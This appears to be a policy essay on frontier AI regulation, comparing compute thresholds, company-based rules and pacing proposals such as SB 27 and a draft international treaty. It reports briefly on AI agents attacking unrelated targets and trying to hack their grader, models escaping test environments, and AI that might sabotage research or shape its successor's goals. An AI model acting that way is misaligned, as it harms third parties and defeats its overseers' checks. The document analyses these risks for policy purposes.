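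*Distillation* also weakens the link. A developer uses the answers of a large model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and California's definition doesn't add the teacher's training to the student's total. If one company trains both, the law at least covers the teacher. If an outsider collects the teacher's answers through a paid account and trains a student on them, the law may cover neither the student nor its maker. To address this problem, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing for them.

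Better training methods and better data have the same effect, and they are harder to see from outside. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three older families of models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation, and the commenter found no algorithm in the Gopher paper that would obviously explain the difference. This is only one test, and an easy one by current standards, but it suggests that two developers using the same amount of compute can produce quite different models, even if neither is trying to get around a law.

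If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train can be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned in their Carnegie Endowment paper that rules keyed to training compute might quickly become outdated, and these efficiency gains are the main reason.

Finally, a model can do better if it uses more computing on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. None of the laws in the table counts this computing, and counting it would hardly help because the amounts are so small. A million tokens of reasoning may determine whether a model solves a hard problem, but a model with 100 billion parameters needs only about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to write them, which is one fifty-millionth of the European threshold.

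### What Anthropic disclosed

Until late 2026, outsiders could only estimate the extent of these effects at the leading American companies, which keep their training compute secret. In December McCandlish, by then at Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The disclosure came with an article by Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which considers pretraining loss as an alternative measure.

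This is a problem for the American state laws, because they all apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, a leading AI company, apparently did not meet the legal definition of a frontier model, so SB 53 did not require transparency reports for them. Anthropic publishes long reports on its major models anyway. The law still applies to the company itself if even one of its models is above the threshold.

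One Anthropic model is probably above the computing threshold in the state laws. Nesov points out that McCandlish wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then cut the requirement to a third. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations and stay outside the state laws.

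If Nesov is right, Anthropic's strongest models are also its largest, so training compute may well still track capability within one company and one year. The correlation no longer holds well between years or between companies, and a compute threshold written into law has to work across both. According to backslashN, the disclosure is also a problem for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large groups of chips, because a secret project is easier to hide if a frontier model needs fewer chips than the drafters assumed.

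### Who would be covered at 10²⁵

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, and two recent proposals would do so. Anthropic wrote the first, a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. The second, California's AB 1, was introduced on December 7 and would strengthen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10²⁵, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, objected to Anthropic's draft bill as soon as it began to circulate. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, he argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small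 ones, so the rule might protect the large ones from competition, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The same article puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

A rough calculation supports the claim that a startup could easily cross a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At 40% efficiency, that much computing takes about 7 million hours on an H100 chip. If a developer can rent the chip for $2 an hour, the final training run costs about $14 million. Many startups with good investors could afford that, whereas 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Prices also fall over time, so a fixed threshold becomes less selective every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.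 The numbers above 10²⁵ would be larger.

Sacks's comparison with 10²⁷ is less convincing, because it sets the proposed line against the very largest models, while McCandlish was describing most of what one leading company had released in a year. Both figures could be correct, in which case no threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ separates frontier models from the rest. A line at 10²⁶ misses most of Anthropic's recent models, and lowering it to 10²⁵ would cover more of them but also startups' models of ordinary ability. Both men have an interest in the outcome, since Sacks invests in startups and Anthropic could afford to comply with almost any rule.

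The best reply to Sacks is that a law can set a low compute threshold and still apply its costly duties only to large developers, as the state laws already do with a revenue test. A startup that trains a model above 10²⁶ in California has to report critical safety incidents, but it does not need the published safety framework that SB 53 requires of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. With the same test, a threshold of 10²⁵ would place little burden on most of the companies Sacks wants to protect, at least until they grew large enough to afford it. Mowshowitz also rejects the idea that such laws favour the leading laboratories, arguing that the new Californian bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because the meaningful restrictions apply only to them.

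Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a covered model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Sacks's point about cost still holds, because a company has to test and document a model to show that it is nowhere near that level. But the number of companies that would pay this cost depends much more on the size test than on whether the computing threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

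A revenue test would also miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing. Such a laboratory could train an extremely capable model in private while facing only the lighter duties. A spending test would cover it, and SB 27, a second Californian bill from December 2026, uses one. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵. Any company with that budget can easily afford a $14 million training run, so the spending test would almost entirely determine which developers the law covers.

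## Regulate the companies that build the most capable models

If a spending test almost entirely decides whom a law covers, lawmakers could drop the computing threshold and regulate the company itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this approach, which they call *entity-based regulation*, in the July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper that also criticised rules on uses. The law would cover a developer because of the kind of company it is, and would apply to its risky activities as a whole, including those unrelated to any particular model.

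Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on general-purpose models counts, so work on a bank's fraud detector or a face-recognition program doesn't. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they would consider a different amount, a test that counts only spending on computing, or a mixed test that keeps a compute threshold as an intermediate step.

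They say much less about what the companies would have to do, partly because they may disagree with each other about it. They commit only to transparency requirements of some kind. Under the lightest rules, companies would disclose how they train and test models, guard against disloyal staff and monitor their own use of AI. Stricter rules might require a company to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to bring in independent auditors for its riskiest decisions. Under the strictest, the government would oversee laboratories as it oversees nuclear power plants, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances.

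### Why a company is a steadier target

Most legislators are not AI experts, but they can follow which companies lead the field and roughly how much those companies spend. The list of leading companies and their spending also change more slowly than the models do.

Training compute is also getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, repeat a stage that crashed, or try a method that failed. If models start to learn continuously after release, nearly all the compute they ever use might count as training. If two states answer these questions differently, the same model could count as a frontier model in only one of them.

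The boundaries of a model are unclear because developers adjust weights, combine several models and connect them to other software. A law that requires a report on every new model therefore has to define "new". A definition that includes small adjustments would require a report after each one, while a narrower definition could miss an important change. A law that regulates the company can avoid this problem by requiring regular reports on whatever the company is training, storing or using, plus an extra report before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

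Some dangers arise only when models work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose best model is a highly capable agent that knows no dangerous biology, and who also has a much weaker model that has this knowledge. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but the pair might be. Other dangers come from a company's own conduct rather than its models. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent both.

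American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products stay safe only as long as the bank's procedures work, so much of financial and insurance law already applies to the institution and varies with its size. AI services are more like banking in this respect, because developers keep changing them while millions of people use them, and attackers keep finding new ways to trick them.

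### Covering a danger that nobody can name yet

A rule that targets companies covers the same few firms whether a disaster starts with a stolen model, a malicious customer or a lab accident. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should, for now, mainly help the public and the government find out which of these dangers are real. They oppose rules that apply only to models with a known dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for it.

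The break-ins of 2026 show the advantage of a company rule. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill whose coverage depends on both the company and the model. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, they would have 72 hours to do so, and the duty would apply to any model that escapes from a test environment. But the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models apparently used no more than that. If one of those escaped, the company would not have to report it. A rule based only on the company could require a report whichever model was involved.

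Lawmakers can choose which companies to regulate without a risk model, but they still need one to decide what those companies must look for. After leaving the government, Ball drafted a federal statute along these lines, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", defined as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by one of four routes: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model largely on its own, and a model's escape from human control. The list leaves out economic disruption and concentration of power. This approach is still a real improvement over a rule that needs a risk model for both decisions, because if a new danger appears, lawmakers can add a duty for companies that the law already covers.

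### Leicht's case for regulating inputs

Leicht reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Is Not A Product*, arguing that product regulation suits AI badly. A product regulator looks for harm in one field, but the same ability in a general-purpose model often does both harm and good. Leicht expects biosecurity specialists, anti-fraud campaigners and unions each to demand restrictions to prevent the harm they know best, but few people would lobby to protect the benefits lost to those restrictions.

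Product law also assumes that either the user or the developer is responsible for what a tool does. That assumption is harder to maintain if an AI agent works for many people at once or follows vague instructions. Some harms also come from many products combined. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, a review of any single phone or app would have missed it.

Leicht would instead regulate inputs, meaning the companies that build the models and whoever controls the data, computing power and models. Leicht openly accepts that this approach will allow some scams, job losses and crimes that narrower rules could have prevented.

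The essay is more convincing against product rules than for company rules. Safety reports from a handful of developers would not have revealed what smartphones were doing to teenagers either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests looking at distribution for effects of this kind, for instance by having the services that host models report how many people download or use them. Developers disclose little about downstream impact, averaging 15% in that category of a 2024 transparency index. Leicht's argument is much stronger for internal use and for races between developers, because product law barely covers internal use and a desperate company in a race may ignore it.

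### One laboratory under four rules

Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, shows how far the two kinds of trigger can diverge. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball describes it as spending large sums on research while planning to release nothing until it has built "superintelligence". Its accounts are private, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose it spends $1.2 billion a year, earns nothing and has never used more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model. It then trains one with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it only internally.

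| Rule | Test | Duties before the larger run | Duties after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Over $1 billion spent in a year | All | All |
| Ball's draft statute | At least $1 billion spent in 36 months | Published safety framework | Published safety framework |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶, with a revenue test for the main duties | None | Incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Model above 10²⁶, with revenue and spending tests for heavier duties | None | Incident reports |

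A company rule would apply to the laboratory from the start. The two laws with a compute threshold would not cover it until the larger run and would require little of it afterwards.

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, was meant to close this gap but does so only partly. An earlier draft used revenue alone, and *Congress moves at tech pace* called the resulting gap the "Ilya loophole" and welcomed its closure. But to count as a "large" developer under the bill, a company needs both at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months and more than $50 million in revenue over the same period, and this laboratory lacks the revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish a report on each new model, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan ties that duty to deployment, which the bill defines as making a model available to outsiders. The government could still order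 the laboratory to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it knew about the model. Requiring a company to meet either threshold, rather than both, would close most of the gap.

Conversely, a startup could cross the model threshold while spending far less than $1 billion, since renting enough chips for a single run just above 10²⁶ costs roughly $140 million. Ball also mentions Character.AI, whose companion chatbots are popular but whose research budget is probably too small to meet his spending test. His draft would therefore separately require companies with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States to publish how they intend their models to behave.

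### Counting the billion

Companies might try to avoid a spending test by rearranging their accounts, most obviously by splitting research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts have long dealt with this tactic. Judges can "pierce the corporate veil" and treat a subsidiary and its owner as one, and banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies. So few firms work at the frontier that an attempt to hide one would be easy to notice. Ball's draft adds together the spending of affiliates and generally treats a 25% voting stake as control.

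This deals well with shell companies, but ordinary accounting choices can matter just as much. A laboratory that spends $400 million a year never meets a test of $1 billion a year, but it meets a test of $1 billion over 36 months during its third year. If a developer buys chips for $1 billion and spreads the cost over five years, its accounts show $200 million a year. Ball's draft counts expenditures as American accounting standards recognise them, which might let the developer report the smaller figure. The July bill counts money when the company pays or owes it, however the company books it. Neither adjusts for differences in price, though a firm that designs its own chips may pay much less for the same research than a startup that rents them.

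Timing is another weakness. Under Ball's draft, a company that newly meets the spending test must publish its framework within 120 days of the spending appearing in its audited accounts. A company that is audited annually and met the test in February might publish nothing until the summer of the following year. The sample statute in the Carnegie paper handles timing better because it includes planned spending.

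### Clear coverage, vague duties

Listing the companies is much easier than deciding what to require of them. Ball's draft requires each company's framework to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and criteria for halting training, but the company chooses both. A company could comply by setting thresholds so high that no model would meet them, though critics could read the framework and object.

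The July FRONTIER Act would go further for the roughly five largest developers. Each would hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how to calculate either quantity for a new model, so two competent assessors could easily disagree. Bank regulation offers little guidance, because supervisors can compare a bank's capital with its loans and have many past failures to learn from.

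Some vagueness is deliberate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, recommends that the government set principles and let companies decide how to meet them. This works reasonably well for a duty to prevent the theft of models, since security specialists can test a company's defences, but less well for a duty to manage risks that nobody has measured. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against official safety standards before the companies use or release them. The evaluators would judge whether models meet the standards, but the government would still have to write them.

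### Who gets caught by mistake, and who gets away

Large technology companies do a lot of work unrelated to frontier AI. A law that made Google vet every employee or audit every system would burden people who work on maps and phones. Careful drafting can avoid most of this burden. Ball's draft lets a company exclude models that could not cause a catastrophe, if it explains why, and the July bill applies its framework only to frontier models. But both limits require someone to decide which models to cover, and regulating companies was attractive largely because it avoided that decision.

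Outside contractors are harder to cover. Meta and Google both had incidents in 2026 during tests that involved other firms. Ball's draft counts payments to contractors as the developer's own spending and requires controls on suppliers, so a developer can't avoid regulation by outsourcing its research. But a specialist firm that tests models for several laboratories would have no duties of its own under the draft. The California report considers extending whistleblower protection to contractors' workers, which would help outsiders learn of problems at those firms, but it notes that developers might need additional reporting channels.

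The most serious gap is small firms that build powerful models cheaply. Caputo (2025) warns that regulators may no longer be able to concentrate on a few large companies if pretraining loses its importance. A spending test is less vulnerable to this problem than a compute threshold because it counts money spent at every stage, but it still misses a firm that distils a leading model for a few million dollars. The July bill would make this worse over time, because officials could raise its thresholds but never lower them. Foreign makers of open-weight models are also largely out of reach. A statute might cover a Chinese developer, but American officials could not inspect its laboratory or recall weights already downloaded.

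Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this. They write that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest a second rule for the companies just behind the leaders, if there are few enough of them, and large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. They are wary of restricting who may possess powerful models, since that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Even then, they would keep the rule on leading companies, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. The rule would therefore be useful as an early warning, but governments would have only a few months at most to act on it if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that public models trail the best ones by no more than that.

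## Slow capability research itself

*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping them. Its supporters want more time to prepare than a rule on companies would give through early warning, and they hope to gain it by slowing the research that produces new capabilities.

The idea of slowing capability research spread quickly in 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. In September, Amodei endorsed the idea. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed Amodei but that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

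### Why speed might be the danger

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei starts his case from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

He also cites the Hugging Face break-in, in which, as he describes it, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

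The break-in alone would justify containing tests better, which is possible without slowing research. The break-in is a reason to slow down only if capabilities are growing faster than precautions improve, so the argument depends heavily on Amodei being right about recursive self-improvement.

Amodei did not support a slowdown in 2023, when an earlier open letter called for a pause, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world, and he writes that studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models. He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

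*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues for slower AI progress on grounds that do not depend on any one danger. Congress may need longer to pass a bill than developers need to build a new generation of models. People who defend computer networks may still be struggling with Mythos when somebody releases an equally capable model for anyone to download. Quarterly safety reports are not much use if a disaster can develop between two of them. Leicht thinks slower progress might let society adapt to these changes with fewer drastic measures. He therefore calls pacing potentially decent "accelerationist" policy, because the worst outcome for the industry would be a government takeover after a crisis.

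Slowing capability research appeals to lawmakers who do not know which risk model is right. If the danger is that capabilities outpace preparation, a limit on the pace targets that danger whether the harm would come from terrorists, rogue systems or mass unemployment. Such a limit does nothing about harm from models that already exist. It is also very imprecise, because at this stage the same research usually makes AI better at both hacking and medical assistance.

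### Amodei's principles for legislation

In November, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and discusses a proposal under which companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

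Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei chose a waiting period because recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. Anthropic has for years used AI to speed up arithmetic on its chips and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model might design its successor without any human understanding how. A ban on AI-assisted research would forbid both. A waiting period lets the company keep using its older models for all of this work, so the regulator doesn't have to decide which tasks are harmless.

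For the final principle, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland considers limits on research computing more promising. Lifland expects disputes over what counts as an unacceptable risk, because so little is known about how to measure it, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

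Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could achieve a great deal. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn, with high confidence, how to build AI systems that are more capable than people and do what people want. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts,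 without arguing for it, that good practice and moderate caution will be enough. The criticism is fair, though Lifland's much longer estimate is also a judgment that nobody can yet check.

Anthropic has begun small trials of its own. It adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period and postponed a pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's group used a forecasting model to estimate that keeping the 14-day period throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day period that started in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement would delay the two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Postponing the pretraining run would cause a delay of only two or three days, probably because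 research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

All these figures are medians from very wide distributions, and they assume that automated research speeds itself up roughly as the group expects. They are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

### Four ways to slow American laboratories

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development and campaigns for a slowdown. In August it published a set of domestic policy options. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues call their proposals tentative and say they spent most of a week on them.

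The simplest way to slow capability research is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally. Regulators could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Inspectors would then have very little to interpret, because any large training run would be a violation.

A milder rule would set minimum shares for how a company uses its computing, for example at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. It could still do capability research with that computing, but its competitors would get the results too. The government would measure how capable the best models were and adjust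 the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

An alternative to minimum shares is a *deployment lag*, which would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finishes training. It works like Amodei's waiting period but is at least three times as long. Besides slowing progress, it delays the point when an AI system is capable enough to sabotage research or to shape its successor's goals to match its own.

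In the long term, the group would prefer a ceiling on risk, with independent assessors estimating how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and could advance whenever they had a strong argument that it was safe. The post's example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month. This is less strict than it sounds, because a company that stayed just below the limit for a year would run a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). The group admits that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it. By December the group was arguing that pacing based on safety arguments was not the right method for now.

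### A treaty that bans some research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, goes much further. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Lifland lists it among the international deals worth seeking.

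The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the estimate given earlier, so another training run of that size would be illegal. Governments would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a group that hid a few chips from inspectors could not quickly train a model that large.

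A limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve, so the treaty also bans research that advances toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or that would make the treaty harder to verify. A mathematician with a new idea for training models more efficiently might break the law without using any chips. Existing AI applications would remain available.

If the danger lies in new capabilities, restricting the research that produces them would target it more accurately than any other rule in the debate, since almost no route to them would remain. But the restriction would also block a huge amount of other work, because much of the forbidden research is ordinary computer science. In the United States, a ban on publishing it would face stronger free-speech objections than a licence requirement for releasing model weights. MIRI's researchers concede that the political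 will for an agreement to restrict this research does not exist.

### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the first detailed pacing bill in California, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker, at the press conference, gave misuse, misalignment, jobs, the economy and the environment as reasons for slowing down. SB 11, introduced the same day, would impose an outright moratorium.

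SB 27 contains two main restrictions, both due to start on April 1, 2027. The *R&D compute cap* limits the share of a company's computing that may go to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The *deployment lag* bars a company from using a model to automate frontier research for a period after the developer last changed the model's weights. During the lag, the company may still train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security.

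The bill leaves both numbers blank, so nobody can say yet how strict it is. If a company uses 60% of its computing for research, a hypothetical 40% cap would immediately cut its research computing by a third. But if the company's total computing doubles every year, research computing would return to its old level in about seven months and then grow as fast as before. The cap would therefore delay research only once, unless officials kept lowering it.

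A lag, by contrast, slows research more as AI progress accelerates. Suppose AI assistance doubles the speed of research every two years. Researchers who have to use three-month-old models then work about 8% more slowly than they would with current ones. If the speed doubles every four months, the same lag makes them about 41% slower. Lifland and colleagues like combining the two measures because the cap has a strong effect at once and the lag matters most after AI systems have taken over much of the research.

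From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could limit progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing to go to safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

The restrictions apply to companies that pass the spending test described earlier. SB 27 would cover the imaginary laboratory that sells nothing before its larger training run, if it spent enough of its money on models above 10²⁵. The cap would restrict this laboratory much more than Google, which could use the rest of its chips to serve its billions of users. The laboratory has no customers, so it would have to rent out its remaining chips, use them for more safety research or leave them idle.

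### How companies could avoid it

Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors, but they worry most that both restrictions apply only to work with models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations. A company could wait to use its large new models and do its research with small new ones. They believe training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow.

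This problem is more serious if the older models are smaller. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier, a model just below 10²⁵ could not soon match one that took 10²⁶, so a lag of several months would still work. But many of Anthropic's 2026 models took considerably less than 10²⁶. If the older model took 2 × 10²⁵, a model just below 10²⁵ would catch up in under eight months. Efficiency may also be growing faster than threefold a year, particularly if AI systems do more of the research.

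The spending test has the same loophole because it counts only research on models above 10²⁵. A company could avoid the cap entirely by moving enough work to smaller models to bring its counted spending below $1 billion.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Startups would not be affected, since the bill would still apply only to the biggest spenders. The change would slow routine work inside those companies, where a small new program for sorting training data might have to wait as long as a frontier model.

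Research could also move to other firms. A startup could buy access to a new model on the day of its release and immediately use it for AI research, which would not count toward the developer's cap. If the developer then bought the startup or licensed its methods, it would get the results the law had forbidden it to produce. Lawmakers could restrict such deals, but they would find it hard to distinguish evasion from ordinary licensing and hiring.

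Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing, but independent verification would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Only the attorney general could seek penalties, which could reach $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day.

Even April 2027 may be too late for the bill's supporters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks there is about an even chance that AI will match top human researchers at AI research by May 2027. The others in the group expect it somewhat later that year. They hope SB 27 would gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". A federal law might also override the bill. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, a bipartisan draft in Congress would block state laws on AI model development for three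 years.

Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. That danger remains, but Mowshowitz changed position after coming to believe that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who doubts this has much less reason to accept a bill whose most important numbers are missing.

### The cost of waiting

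Amodei has a personal reason to care about the benefits lost in a slowdown. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, every year of delay means some people die who would otherwise have lived.

As a rough calculation, suppose that advanced AI could prevent half of the world's 60 million or so annual deaths, and that a slowdown postponed this by one year. About 30 million more people would die, or 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be justified only if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that an extra year would remove a tenth of it should therefore accept the delay, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject it even if the extra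 year would remove the risk entirely.

The real loss might be smaller, because a cap on research computing leaves more chips for customers, including scientists who use current models to look for drugs. The loss of economic benefits might be smaller too, since most businesses are still learning to use the models they have. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested moving computing from research to customers, and that even David Sacks, who opposed the 10²⁵ threshold, has argued for using more of it on great products and less on a potentially uncontrollable process. But if the cures depend on models much more capable than today's, extra access to today's models will not make up for the delay.

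Extra time does not reduce risk by itself either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that safe AI development depends on the ability to make progress on safety, evaluate risk, and restrain capabilities when safety requires it. Restraint is valuable when the first two fall short, but it reduces risk only if people use the time to improve them. SB 27 partly addresses this by letting officials set a minimum for safety computing. A pause that sent researchers home would waste much of the time gained, and unused progress could build up and be released when the pause ended.

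### Rivals abroad

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the most dangerous models may come from China. Amodei would keep export controls on chips and seek an understanding with China on safety. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline for AI incidents. As Mowshowitz summarises his position, the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

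Lifland and colleagues argue that domestic pacing also slows China. Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if both improved more slowly. This is a good reply if copying explains most of China's progress, but a weak one if Chinese laboratories would soon make the same discoveries themselves.

Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the automation of white-collar work by up to five months. If the best public models, many of them Chinese, are only a few months behind, that delay could erase the American lead. Lifland accepts this and concludes that the many years of slowdown he wants are impossible without an international agreement. A short domestic slowdown is easier to defend against the objection about China, but it provides much less safety.

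Leicht doubts that the objection will be decisive. Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough, and events volatile enough, that Congress and the president may soon be willing to constrain AI progress with or without a deal.

### Who would benefit

A company that leads a race has an interest in slowing it down. Terry, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), notes in the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also admits that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law normally forbids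 rival companies from agreeing to slow product development, and customers have good reason to want that law enforced.

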